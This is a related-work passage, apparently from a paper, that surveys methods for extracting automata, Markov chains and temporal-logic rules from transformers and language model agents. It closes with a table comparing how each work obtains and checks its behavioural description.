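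*Willful Disobedience* (2026) uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and tool descriptions, so its rules are even further from observed behaviour.

*Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) comes closer to LEXR's loop. From four traces of a grid game, its program learned a safety rule that separated the good traces from the bad ones but was clearly spurious. Repeating the search with one more trace, which served as a counterexample, produced a better rule. This rule compares the player's coordinates with those of the holes, so it carries over to other boards.

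### Automata extracted from transformers

*Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) approximates a transformer's internal computation with a continuous-state machine, then applies L* to that machine. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024) argues that the resulting automaton matches the machine instead of the transformer, and extracts automata without the approximation.

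In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) study language models, which assign probabilities to words. Weighted automata can also do this because their transitions carry numbers. For a single-layer transformer, they first rewrite attention as a recurrence with two running sums. They then record the model's output for every beginning and ending up to length θ in a table similar to the one L* uses, and compress the table into an automaton.

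This table has about 132,000 entries for three symbols and θ = 5, and would have about 10^20 for 100,000 tokens and θ = 2. Their separate algorithm needs only random outputs from a model. It tests, with confidence 1 − δ, whether the output distribution is within ε of one that some weighted automaton defines.

The works above use different parts of LEXR's loop:

| Work | System | Where the description comes from | How the researchers check it |
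|---|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues | language model agents | automaton built from the agents' logs | new logs |
| Lopez-Miguel and colleagues | one language model agent | Markov chain built from its logs | trial use as guidance for smaller models |
| Roy and colleagues (PriTL) | policies given as Markov chains | formula found by enumeration | calculated probabilities |
| Agarwal and colleagues | one-layer transformer | automaton built from a table of outputs | random test with ε and δ |
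| Alamdari and colleagues | language model agents | formula that people supply | evaluation on each log |
| *BEAVER* | five language models | property fixed in advance | random prompts, 95% confidence |

None of them runs the whole loop on a large language model, which would mean learning a formula, testing it randomly, returning counterexamples to the learner, and producing a PAC certificate.
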